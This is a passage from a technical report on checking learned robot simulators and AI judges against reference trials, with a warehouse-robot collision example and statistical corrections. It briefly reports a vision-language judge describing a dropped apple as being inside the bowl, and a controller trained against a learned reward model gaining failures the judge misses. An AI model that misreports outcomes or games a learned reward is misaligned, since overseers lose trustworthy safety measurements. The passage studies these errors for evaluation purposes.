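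Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, report unusually close agreement on absolute success rates. They ran eight versions of a robot-arm controller from the same 300 starting states in their learned simulator, PrimeSim, and in LIBERO, a conventional simulator of household tasks. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.99. They differed by 2.8 percentage points on average and by 7 at most.

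A second learned simulator, used as a comparison, had a correlation of 0.91 but ranked the best controller below the next two. The three best versions had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85% in LIBERO, while this simulator put them at 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%, underestimating them by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. For someone choosing which version to deploy, ranking the best one too low is the mistake that matters most.

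PrimeSim also stayed accurate when the researchers trained a controller inside it for 200 steps. The controller's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and PrimeSim's estimates stayed within 1.6 points of the LIBERO rates. At least over this short training run, the controller's improvement in PrimeSim did not come from exploiting PrimeSim's errors.

These comparisons don't support a claim about rare failures. A gap of 2.8 points is small for controllers that fail in 15–71% of runs, but it is almost three times the warehouse company's limit. The reference was also another simulator, so a faithful imitation of LIBERO would reproduce any errors it makes about friction or contact. A learned simulator can also produce the correct success rate with incorrect physics. PrimeSim scored around 70 in tests of the robot's own movement but only 37.1 in a separate test of how objects respond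 to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping, where it still beat five other models.

Quevedo and colleagues, whose simulator later became known as WorldGym, also used LIBERO as the reference for success rates, and compared simulated robot movements with real recordings. Arm movements closely matched the recordings, but realistic interaction with objects remained difficult. The simulator underrated familiar actions, meaning those from the controller whose runs supplied the training data, and overrated unfamiliar ones. This is a particular problem for safety testing because a new controller that behaves unlike the old one would get an unearned advantage over it. The controllers in their study were still ranked correctly despite this bias, but two controllers with closer success rates might not be.

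### Whether the simulated failures are the right ones

The main experiment in *WorldFailBench* checked failures in seven learned simulators against those in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots. Five controllers attempted each of 20 tasks 50 times in RoboTwin, and the researchers ran the same controllers from matching starting conditions in the learned simulators. Experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage of the task at which the run went wrong.

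Two batches of runs differ somewhat even in the same environment, so the researchers repeated the RoboTwin runs and compared the batches. This repeat-run baseline shows how well a perfect simulator could be expected to do.

| Measure | RoboTwin against itself | Seven learned simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 to 33.5 points |
| Correlation of controllers' success rates | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
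| Correlation of how often controllers fail at each stage | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| Correct direction when a scene change alters the success rate | 95% to 100% | 26% to 76% |
| Average error in the size of that change | 0.5 to 2 points | 46 to 72 points |

The simulator with the best success-rate correlation, at 0.60, had a stage correlation of only 0.05. So even if a simulator gives some idea of which controller fails more often, it may give almost no idea of the stage at which each one fails. In one task, a robot had to arrange blocks by size. One controller failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the RoboTwin runs and while placing it in 16%. In DreamDojo, one of the learned simulators, the figures were 6% and 46%, which would have led an engineer relying on it to work on placing instead of grasping.

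The researchers also checked whether rollouts in the learned simulators had failed only because they ran out of time. They extended 3,500 failed rollouts that had reached the original limit, and only 17 then succeeded.

The last two rows of the table concern the boundary between success and failure. The researchers moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighbouring conditions whose success rates in RoboTwin differed by at least 30 points. They chose 60 such pairs and measured the rates again with new random seeds, so that lucky runs during the search would not exaggerate the differences. The seven simulators understated the change in success rate in 400 of the 420 comparisons.

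In one case, a robot had to adjust a bottle, and its success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers turned the bottle from −60° to −80°. Of seven learned simulators, four predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a decrease of only 20 percentage points.

The 420 comparisons share the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent. The researchers also chose the pairs because the change in RoboTwin was large, and a simulator that ignored the rotation, or responded to it at random, would nearly always show a smaller change. The result of 400 out of 420 is therefore better evidence that these simulators miss sharp boundaries than that they shrink every effect by a similar amount. Missing sharp boundaries is still a problem for a safety test. If a warehouse robot stops in time for a person two metres away but not for one at 1.8 metres, the company needs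 the simulator to show the difference.

In the same benchmark's LIBERO test, some simulators erred in the other direction. One controller's success at putting a book in a holder fell from 100% to 70% when the book was rotated another 10°. Three learned simulators predicted 0% in both positions, so they underestimated the controller's reliability and also failed to show where it dropped.

A smaller test used 400 real runs of a humanoid robot that swept up rubbish and collected clothes. The average error in the frequency of each failure type was lower here, from 9.2 to 23.6 points across six simulators. The test had no repeat-run baseline for the real robot, so it is unclear how much of this error is chance. Good agreement on one task also didn't carry over to the other. The simulator A2World had a failure-type correlation of 0.51 for sweeping and −0.21 for clothes, although these correlations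 are unstable with only four controllers per task.

### Success after actions that should fail

For a safety test, the most worrying error is optimism bias. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, measure it by changing a successful sequence of actions into one that should fail. Let $a^-$ be the changed actions, $\hat v$ the simulated video and $v^*$ what would really happen, and let $Y$ be 1 if the task succeeds. Then

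$$\mathrm{OB}=\Pr\big(Y(\hat v)=1\;\big|\;a^-,\;Y(v^*)=0\big).$$

An optimism bias of 0 means that every failure remains a failure in the simulator, and a bias of 1 means that every one becomes a success. With a perfect judge, $1-\mathrm{OB}$ is the failure sensitivity for this set of failures.

The changes imitate six common ways a robot hand fails: gripping too weakly, letting go too early, letting the object slip while carrying it, shaking on contact, tilting the wrist and overshooting the object. Because the starting scene stays the same, a simulator can get the right answer only by responding to the actions.

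Six of the 12 model configurations took motor commands as input. They preserved between 12.8% and 48.7% of the failures, so each showed success after more than half of the actions that should have failed. The other six took instructions in words and preserved between 30.8% and 87.2%. But their instructions described the failure, and a description is much easier to follow than a slightly weaker grip in a list of numbers. Only the motor-command results are relevant to testing a control program.

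More training on demonstrations made the bias worse in one case. The small version of DreamDojo completed 14% of normal tasks and preserved 48.7% of failures. After further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, it completed 92% of tasks but preserved only 23.1% of failures. A version seven times larger preserved 12.8%, both before and after such training. Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to robot datasets that consist mainly of successful demonstrations. A network trained on them can predict most recordings well by predicting success, whatever the exact commands are.

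The percentages are best treated as rough. Nearly all are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. With that many cases, 48.7% would have a 95% interval of about 34% to 64%. Oddly, the small DreamDojo also succeeded in 14% of normal runs but apparently in 51% of runs that should fail. This is possibly because the evaluation tests for a changed rollout that still resembles the normal one, so it may partly count a model's failure to respond to actions as success.

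Yang and colleagues also assume in their main test that the changed actions would fail, without running them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kinds of changes at several strengths and ran the results in LIBERO. In their main test set, 1,196 of 1,680 changed sequences still succeeded. A simulated success after a tilted wrist is therefore not necessarily an error. Many of the changes were mild, however, so this doesn't mean that most of the *MiraBench* labels are wrong.

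The bias remained when they counted only the 484 verified failures. Their main model, Cosmos Policy, predicts both what the robot will see and how likely a run is to succeed. It gave 79% of the failures a success score above 0.5. The average score was nearly the same for successful and failed actions, so the scores barely distinguished between them.

Their repair, CureWM, changes the model's training data but not the network's design. The researchers take a successful demonstration, alter the commands from some point on, and run the result. They then train the model further on both the failures and the altered runs that still succeed, because the successes show which changes are harmless.

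| Main LIBERO test | Further training on the official data | CureWM |
|---|---|---|
| Failures scored as successes | 79.6% | 30.2% |
| Successes scored as failures | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Chance of scoring a random success above a random failure | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The 30.2% is the best of four separately trained models, whose average was 38%. The repair also reduced accuracy on successful runs somewhat, as the middle row shows. On another set of LIBERO tasks, the model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, both with and without the repair, but it also scored 99% of successes as failures. A low optimism bias is therefore useless as evidence unless the evaluator also reports the false alarms.

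Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. They classed a simulated failure as success-like if its final image was closer to a recording of the successful run than to one of the failed run. When the simulator was trained only on successful demonstrations, 27 of 30 verified failures were success-like, compared with 10 of 30 after the repair. Human raters also saw an improvement, but they saw success less often than the image measure indicated. In the 15 cases they judged, they saw success in 8 videos before the repair and none after it, while 13 and 6 were success-like by the image measure.

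Which failures the model trained on made a large difference. In a matched comparison, training on 140 altered demonstrations separated the average scores of successful and failed actions by 0.124, while training on 140 ordinary failures of a controller separated them by only 0.014. An altered demonstration starts the same way as a successful run, so the model can learn which command changed the outcome. The two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures, so the shared start may not fully explain the gap. Still, the warehouse company shouldn't assume that adding its incident recordings to the training data will remove optimism bias.

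### Why simulators err in both directions

These findings seem to conflict. Actions that should fail often succeed in learned simulators, but DeepMind's simulator gave success rates that were too low, and the comparison model in the PrimeSim experiment underestimated the best controllers the most.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GroundedDream*, found the opposite pattern when they compared saved versions of a controller in learned simulators and in LIBERO. Two learned simulators overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, so the differences between versions looked smaller. In one example, an object snaps into the gripper before the gripper touches it. They also attribute the overestimates to training data that consists mostly of successes and contains few of the states a controller reaches after a mistake.

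The warehouse claim's formula for the simulated failure rate, rearranged as $q=f+(s-f)\,p$, can reconcile the two patterns. Suppose the simulator reproduces 70% of real failures ($s$) and turns 15% of real successes into failures ($f$). A weak controller with a real failure rate of 70% then fails in 53.5% of simulated runs, while a strong one with a real failure rate of 10% fails in 20.5%. The simulator makes the weak controller look better and the strong one look worse, shrinking the difference between them from 60 points to 33. The two errors cancel when the real failure rate $p$ equals $f/(f+1-s)$, which is one third in this example. Real and simulated failure rates would still be perfectly correlated, because all controllers lie on the same line.

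Each error has its own likely cause. Training on successes lowers $s$, since the network tends to complete the task even after bad commands. Visual artefacts raise $f$ because they can turn a success into a failure, as when a cup dissolves while the robot is carrying it, but rarely turn a failure into a success. DeepMind's team says its simulator is weak at contact with small objects and shows an object appearing from nowhere during a grasp. In the PrimeSim experiment, the best controller's success rate dropped from 85% to 66.7% in the comparison model, so that model must have turned at least 21.5% of the controller's successes into failures.

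Two common fixes change different terms. Liu and colleagues added failed runs to the training data and trained the simulator on its own rollouts, which raised its chance of scoring a successful action sequence above a failed one from 0.71 to 0.79. They then added a second network that compares several seconds of simulated motion with what actually happened after the same commands, which raised the chance to 0.85. The estimated success rates also moved closer to those in LIBERO. Improving the picture quality alone might lower $f$ but would not change the network's tendency to predict success.

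If $s$ and $f$ differ between controllers, the points no longer lie on one line and the order can reverse.

The formula also shows why a pessimistic simulator is not a safe choice for rare failures. With the same $s$ and $f$, a warehouse program that collides in 0.5% of deliveries would have a simulated rate of 15.3%, and one that collides in 2% would have 16.1%. The second program collides four times as often, but the simulated rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which is about 1.6 standard errors even with 10,000 rollouts for each program. The simulator would also miss 30% of the real collisions.

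### What each comparison supports

| Study | Reference | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | Real robot | Ranking similar controllers and kinds of scene change; failures that the team reproduced with real props | Absolute rates |
| Quevedo and colleagues | LIBERO for success rates, real recordings for movement | Ranking | Absolute rates |
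| Davies and colleagues | LIBERO | Ranking; absolute rates to within a few points when failures are common | Rates near 1%, or rates in reality |
| Liu and colleagues | LIBERO | Ranking, after training on failures and comparison with recorded motion | Absolute rates from simulators trained mainly on successes |
| *WorldFailBench* | RoboTwin, LIBERO and a real humanoid | Checking a simulator before using its failures | Taking a list of simulated failures, or their causes, at face value |
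| Yang and colleagues | None in the main test, which assumes the failures | Suspicion of any simulated success after unusual actions | An exact failure sensitivity |
| Xu and colleagues | LIBERO and a real arm | Recognising known kinds of failure after repair | Ranking, which they did not test |

The warehouse company can adapt these designs to measure $s$ and $f$ for its own simulator. An engineer takes a recorded delivery in which the robot stopped safely, delays the braking command by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and runs each version on a test track with a dummy. The engineer then runs the same commands in the simulator. The share of real hits that the simulator reproduces estimates $s$ for late braking, and the share of near misses that it turns into hits estimates $f$. Hits should also begin at the same delay on the track and in the simulator. Because the commands are fixed, these trials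 don't test how the control program reacts to generated images. To test that as well, the company has to run several control programs in closed loop, both on the track and in the simulator.

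## Calculating the failure rate with the simulator's errors included

The warehouse company now measures how many real collisions its simulator and judge miss. It stages difficult deliveries on a test track with dummies until the new control program causes 20 collisions, then simulates the same deliveries in closed loop. The simulator and judge report only 8 of the 20 as collisions. The earlier failure rate of 0.5% (50 failures in 10,000 runs) is therefore probably too low. Its 95% interval of 0.38% to 0.66% accounts only for sampling error.

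### An error budget

An error budget lists every source of error with an estimate of its effect on the result. Some errors shift the failure rate in one direction, while others widen the interval around it. If the company doesn't know how large a shift is, it has to widen the interval to allow for it.

| Source of error | How to estimate it | Effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scene selection | Compare the mix of simulated scenes with the log of real deliveries, then reweight | Shifts it; widens the interval if the real mix is uncertain |
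| Model parameters (the network's learned weights) | Retrain with other random seeds and other samples of the recordings | Widens the interval |
| Model form (what the network can't represent or never saw) | Compare with reference trials under several conditions | Shifts it, often by an unknown amount |
| Judge | Compare its labels with the true outcomes | Shifts it; widens the interval when there are few comparisons |
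| Sampling | Calculate it from the numbers of runs and failures | Widens the interval |

Scene selection is often the easiest of these to correct. Suppose the 0.5% applies only to the day shift, the simulated rate at night is 0.9%, and 30% of real deliveries happen at night. The reweighted rate is $0.7\times0.5\%+0.3\times0.9\%=0.62\%$. If the company knows only that the night share is between 20% and 40%, the rate is between 0.58% and 0.66%. (The calculations below leave this correction out.)

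When several errors could each shift the result, their ranges should be added together. Roy and Oberkampf (2011) argue this in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* for the numerical errors of conventional simulations, which behave like a bias in a measuring instrument. If two biases could each be as large as 0.3 percentage points, the total could be 0.6, whereas the usual formula for independent random errors would give only 0.42.

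The entries can also overlap. The 8 out of 20 comes from the simulator and judge together, so it already includes the model's errors on those deliveries. Correcting for it and then adding a separate allowance for the judge would count the judge's errors twice. The separate estimates are useful when there are few reference failures, and for finding which component to improve.

### Nested sampling and probability boxes

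The company can repeat the evaluation in several plausible simulators to see how much the verdict depends on one particular trained network. Roy and Oberkampf describe the general method, nested sampling. An outer loop picks one possible value for everything the engineers don't know, and an inner loop samples whatever varies by chance. For the warehouse, each pass of the outer loop picks a simulator, perhaps one retrained with a new random seed on a different sample of the recorded days, and the inner loop runs 2,000 deliveries in it.

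Suppose five simulators give failure rates of 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 1.2%. With 2,000 runs each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the five rates is 0.38. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between the simulators. Pooling all 10,000 runs would give 0.6%, with an interval of about 0.47% to 0.77%, which doesn't account for those differences. The range to report is 0.2% to 1.2%, and even that is probably too narrow. If the five were random draws from all the plausible simulators, a sixth would have a one-in-three chance of falling outside their range.

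The same runs can show more than a failure rate. Let $x$ be the smallest gap between the robot and any person or shelf during a delivery. Each simulator gives a curve $F(x)$, the share of deliveries with a gap of $x$ or less. The lowest and highest curves form a probability box, or p-box:

$$\underline F(x)\le F(x)\le\overline F(x).$$

*Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) explains that p-boxes are used because a single probability curve may not adequately represent both natural variation and a lack of knowledge. At a gap of zero, the company's p-box runs from 0.2% to 1.2%, and at larger gaps it shows how often near misses might happen.

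A safety requirement must be met at the unfavourable edge of the box. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a beam that must bend less than 5 millimetres with a probability of at least 0.95. If the probability at the unfavourable edge is below 0.95, the beam fails the requirement, even if the rest of the box meets it. By this rule, the warehouse claim of a failure rate below 1% fails, because the rate at the unfavourable edge is 1.2%.

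Some engineers prefer to give the unknown quantity a probability distribution instead of a range. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does this for the failure probabilities of three sensors. For a sensor that has never failed in testing, the distribution is highest at zero and falls quickly. Using a distribution is reasonable when there is a count to base it on, such as 8 out of 20, but it is hard to justify when an engineer knows only that a new floor coating adds between 0 and 1 percentage point to the failure rate.

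Roy and Balch (2012) demonstrate the danger of treating such ignorance as randomness. Suppose two unknown effects each add between 0 and 1 point, so the total could be as high as 2 points. Treating the effects as independent and equally likely to lie anywhere in their ranges gives a 95% upper limit of 1.68 points. This limit is lower only because of the assumption, since nobody has learned anything about either effect.

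### Why retrained copies agree too much

An ensemble of networks trained on the same data, the obvious choice for the outer loop, can understate the simulator's errors. In Singh's legged-robot test, the spread within one ensemble was much smaller than its prediction errors. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points to a general reason: the networks differ only because of randomness in the training procedure, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so their spread doesn't show how the predictions would change if they were trained on other recordings.

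The effect on a failure rate can be large. Suppose the errors of $K$ simulators each have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. Then, on average,

$$\text{variance among the simulators}=\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

$$\text{variance of the error in their average}=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\Big).$$

With five simulators and a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the spread among their estimates is about $0.32\sigma$, while the typical error of their average is $0.96\sigma$, three times as large. Training 100 simulators would reduce that error only to $0.95\sigma$. If none of the recordings show late braking, $\rho$ may well be high for a program that brakes late.

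An ensemble's bias can also be counted as randomness in the world. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of such methods, gives an example in which the networks made similar predictions in a region where all of them were wrong. Their estimate of model uncertainty stayed low there, and their estimate of the noise in the data was too high. In the warehouse, a simulator might treat people stepping out as pure chance because it never learned to recognise a shadow at the corner. More rollouts would then average over an event that a better simulator could predict.

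The outer loop can include more of the error if it varies more than the random seed. For example, the company could resample whole days of recordings, use a different network design, or include a conventional simulator. But the spread still won't include any error that all the alternatives share, and the company needs reference trials to find it.

### Estimating the shared error from reference trials

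Roy and Oberkampf estimate model-form error in two steps. Where there are real measurements, they draw the cumulative curve of the simulated results and that of the real ones, and measure the area between the two:

$$d=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\lvert F(x)-S_n(x)\rvert\,dx,$$

where $F$ is the simulated curve and $S_n$ the curve from $n$ measurements. For example, if a loaded robot really stops after 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 metres, and the simulated stops are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, $d$ is 0.1 metres. The area is in the same units as the measurement and works with very few trials.

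They then fit a line or curve to $d$ across the tested conditions, extrapolate it to the new condition (using zero if the value is negative), and add a margin $P$ for the uncertainty of the fit. Suppose the fit to tests at several lighter loads gives an error of 0.15 metres at 60 kilograms, with a margin of 0.10 metres. The company should then allow for an error of 0.25 metres by counting every simulated delivery that comes that close to a person or shelf as a possible collision. If there are 180 of these in 10,000 runs, the collision rate could be as high as 1.8%. This accounts for errors in braking distance, but not for a simulator that fails to show the person. *Non-deterministic model validation methodology for simulation-based safety assessment of automated vehicles*, by Riedmaier, Schneider and colleagues, applies this kind of validation, including its uncertainties, to automated driving.

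Kennedy and O'Hagan, two statisticians, proposed a more ambitious method in 2001. They add a term for the simulator's error to the statistical model. In the form that *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) gives for a simulator whose parameters have already been chosen, a real observation $y$ under conditions $x$ is

$$y=m(x)+\delta(x)+\epsilon,$$

where $m(x)$ is the simulator's output, $\delta(x)$ is the discrepancy between simulator and reality, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The discrepancy is an unknown function. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe it with a Gaussian process, which assumes in effect that similar conditions have similar discrepancies. Real trials at 20 and 40 kilograms then provide a correction at 30, along with an uncertainty that grows with the distance from the trials.

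The discrepancy is harder to identify when the engineer also wants to learn the simulator's parameters from the same data. Take a conventional braking model in which a robot at speed $v$ on a floor with friction $\mu$ stops after $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 3 metres per second, the real robot stops after 1.15 metres. The model gives this distance with a friction of 0.4 and no discrepancy. It also does so with a friction of 0.5, which gives 0.92 metres, plus a discrepancy of 0.23 metres. Both combinations fit the measurement, but at 4 metres per second the first gives 2.04 metres, while the second gives 1.86 if the discrepancy stays the same.

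This is the method's identifiability problem. Trials at more speeds would help in this example, but only because the discrepancy is assumed to be constant. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) says that, in general, the engineer's prior assumptions about the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how much data is collected. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) says that observed data alone generally can't reveal a systematic bias that nobody has observed.

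The method does better at prediction. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that its parameter estimates are unstable but prove that, under certain conditions, its predictions of the real response become accurate as data accumulate. That suits a video model, because nobody needs to interpret its billions of weights. The company can leave the weights unchanged and estimate the discrepancy in stopping distance directly. It should trust the correction between tested conditions and be much more careful beyond them. A discrepancy in the collision rate itself would be far harder to estimate, because a few dozen real collisions give little information about how it varies from scene to scene.

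### How often AI judges are wrong

A judge makes a false accept when it labels a failed run as safe, and a false reject when it labels a safe run as failed. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language judges on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms from 14 sources. It scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures and the share of successes labeled correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. Judges did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on precise contact, none scored above 0.60. The recordings include no mobile robots, but whether a warehouse robot has collided with something also depends on contact.

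Navasardyan and colleagues read the written reasoning of one judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, and found that it tended to label unclear outcomes as successes. In one recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty, but the judge's reasoning describes the apple as inside it. The researchers read only a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, but if the tendency is common, the judge adds to the simulator's optimism bias.

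Overall accuracy can hide such a tendency or its opposite. RoboFAC-7B, a network trained to detect robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the test videos showed failures, so labelling every video a failure would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample of 30 failures and 30 successes, the network labelled all the failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures.

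Changing the judge's instructions may only replace one kind of mistake with the other. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a case in which a judge with a general instruction accepted 26.1% of failed attempts. An instruction tuned on three demonstrations cut this to zero on the same clips, but the judge then rejected 31.2% of the successes. That might be worthwhile when failures are common, but in the warehouse it would make the automatic count useless, because the judge would label thousands of safe deliveries as collisions.

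Training the judge on the type of robot it will evaluate helps more. In *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new recordings of the robot arm it had trained on. On robots and laboratories it had not seen, it ranked a random success above a random failure with probability 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the general model it started from. The company could therefore train a judge on its own robots, but it shouldn't assume the same accuracy at another site.

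A majority vote among judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In FailBench, the best judge scored 0.76 alone and a vote among the best three scored 0.78. With independent mistakes at the same rates, the vote would have scored roughly 0.82. People can settle the doubtful cases. For *WorldFailBench*, two AI models labelled every video and agreed on 90.1%, and an expert decided the rest. In an audit of the labels on which the models agreed, 97% matched human judgement. The remaining 3% error is small enough for measuring failure rates of 30%, but it is six times the failure rate that the warehouse company reported.

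A judge's accuracy on real video also doesn't carry over to simulated video. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) used the same judge, GPT-5.4, on reference recordings and on rollouts from two learned simulators. The judge's labels matched the true outcomes for 81.6% of the recordings, but for only 64.5% and 66.4% of the rollouts. The drop reflects both errors in the simulated video and any extra mistakes the judge made in reading it. If a simulator reproduces half of the real collisions and the judge recognises 80% of those, the failure sensitivity is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. The company should therefore measure the simulator and judge together, not just the judge.

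### Correcting the reported rate

The formula from the warehouse claim turns the reported failure rate $a$ into a corrected rate, using the failure sensitivity $s$ and the share $f$ of harmless deliveries reported as failures:

$$p=\frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The formula requires $s$ to be greater than $f$, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes as the judge doing better than random guessing. The error estimates below also assume that the rollouts and the reference trials are independent, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly as an assumption.

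The company has $a=0.5\%$ and $s=8/20=0.4$. Suppose also that $f=0.1\%$. Then

$$p=\frac{0.005-0.001}{0.4-0.001}\approx1.0\%.$$

About 10 of the 50 reported collisions are false alarms. The other 40 are 40% of the collisions that would really happen, so the real total would be about 100 in 10,000 deliveries.

With only 20 reference failures, $s$ is very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.64. Putting these values into the formula, with $a$ and $f$ unchanged, gives a corrected rate between about 0.6% and 2.1%. The result that seemed to meet the requirement comfortably no longer supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. It doesn't show that the program fails the requirement either, because part of the interval is below 1%.

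### When the false-alarm rate is uncertain too

Suppose the company got the 0.1% by re-simulating 1,000 recorded deliveries that had ended safely, and one rollout ended in a reported collision. The exact 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Its upper end is higher than the reported failure rate, so all 50 collisions could be false alarms and the real rate could be zero. At the lower end, almost all 50 are genuine, and the corrected rate is 1.2% with $s=0.4$ or 2.6% with $s=0.19$.

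Combining the worst value of each estimate is cautious, but chance is unlikely to push them all in the same direction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a resampling method that accounts for the uncertainties together. For the warehouse, a computer draws new counts for the reference failures and the false alarms from binomial distributions with the observed rates, does the same for the 50 failures in 10,000 rollouts, and recalculates $p$. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results runs from about 0.3% to 2.4%.

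Lee and colleagues give a formula for calculating the interval without resampling. Here it gives 0% to 1.7%. This differs from the resampled interval because it is symmetric apart from a cut-off at zero, while dividing by a small and uncertain $s$ produces a long tail of high rates. With so few reference failures, the resampled interval is safer to report.

The variance formula behind their interval is still useful for planning. With $n$ rollouts, $m_1$ reference failures and $m_0$ harmless reference runs, it is

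$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{\dfrac{a(1-a)}{n}+\dfrac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}+\dfrac{p^2s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}.$$

In the warehouse, $s$ contributes about 45% of the variance, $f$ about 36% and the 10,000 rollouts about 19%. Even an unlimited number of rollouts would shrink the standard error by only a tenth. More reference failures would shrink it more, but if 40% of them kept appearing in the simulator, the interval would narrow around 1.0%, which is the limit.

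### When the failures came from an older robot

Suppose the company had staged no collisions and had instead taken the 20 failures from the incident log of an older version of the robot. The calculation would look the same, but $s$ would describe the old version. This doesn't matter if the old version differed only in colliding more often. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when the share of failures changes, provided that the judge's error rate for each true outcome stays the same. The warehouse simulator must meet this condition too.

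It won't if the new version fails in different ways. Suppose 10 of the old collisions were scrapes against shelves, of which the chain reported 7, and 10 were collisions with people, of which it reported 1. Together they give $s=0.4$. If 80% of the new version's collisions involve people, its sensitivity is

$$0.2\times0.7+0.8\times0.1=0.22,$$

and the corrected rate rises from 1.0% to 1.8%. If 80% are scrapes, $s$ is 0.58 and the rate is 0.7%. (The same concern applies to the staged collisions, if the difficult scenes on the track produce a different mix from ordinary deliveries.)

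*When the World Is the Test Suite* warns that as a controller improves, its remaining failures can shift toward those that the judge can't detect. In one experiment it describes, training a controller against a learned reward model raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. If developers fix every collision that appears in their simulator, the remaining collisions are likely to be ones that it misses.

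Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, marked answers to biology questions from two language models. Youden's $J$, which is $s-f$ in the notation used here, was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Reusing one model's error rates for both could give an apparently confident result in favour of the worse model. The formula also magnifies any mismatch in error rates, because it divides by $J$. With the warehouse's $J$ of about 0.4, an error of 0.1 percentage points in $f$ moves the corrected rate by about 0.25 percentage points.

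The company has no count for calculating the change between versions, so it can treat the change as a range. If engineers think $s$ could be up to 0.1 higher or lower for the new version, the interval for $s$ widens from 0.19–0.64 to 0.09–0.74. With $f$ fixed at 0.1%, the corrected rate is then between 0.5% and 4.5%. If they can't justify any limit on the change, the simulation gives no useful upper limit on the failure rate.

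A few collisions of the new version would be a poor check of whether the old error rates still apply. Suppose the company stages five collisions and the simulator and judge report one. The estimated sensitivity is then 0.2 instead of 0.4, and the approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 0.6. Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for reusing the old error rates. These data fit an unchanged sensitivity, but they fit a sensitivity of 0.2 just as well, and that would put the real collision rate at 2%.

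## Correcting simulated results with real trials

The warehouse company can also correct its simulated failure rate without estimating the failure sensitivity. It runs a random sample of real deliveries, simulates the same deliveries, and subtracts the simulated failure rate from the real one. It then adds the difference to the failure rate from its 10,000 simulated runs.

### Adding the average difference

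Each pair starts from one scene. The control program drives a real delivery, which ends in a collision ($Y_i=1$) or safely ($Y_i=0$). The company then simulates the delivery from its first camera frame, and the judge labels the rollout ($Z_i$, also 1 or 0). With $n$ pairs and $N$ further rollouts labelled $\tilde Z_j$, the corrected failure rate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde Z_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-Z_i).$$

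Suppose that 3 of 300 real deliveries end in a collision, and that the simulator and judge report only 1 collision in the same 300. The difference is 2 in 300, or 0.67 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 0.5% + 0.67%, or about 1.17%.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, however poor the simulator is. Let $p$ be the real failure rate for the intended deliveries and $q$ the simulated one. The first term averages $q$ and the second averages $p-q$, so their sum averages $p$. For example, if the simulator showed a collision in every run, $q$ would be 1 and the second term would average $p-1$, so the sum would still average $p$.

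But $q$ cancels only if it has the same value in both terms. The pairs and the further rollouts must therefore both start from random samples of the intended deliveries, and the pairs must not have been used to build or tune the simulator.

### How many real runs the pairs are worth

Statisticians know this technique as the method of control variates. They usually write it with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

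$$\hat p_\lambda=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar{\tilde Z}-\bar Z),$$

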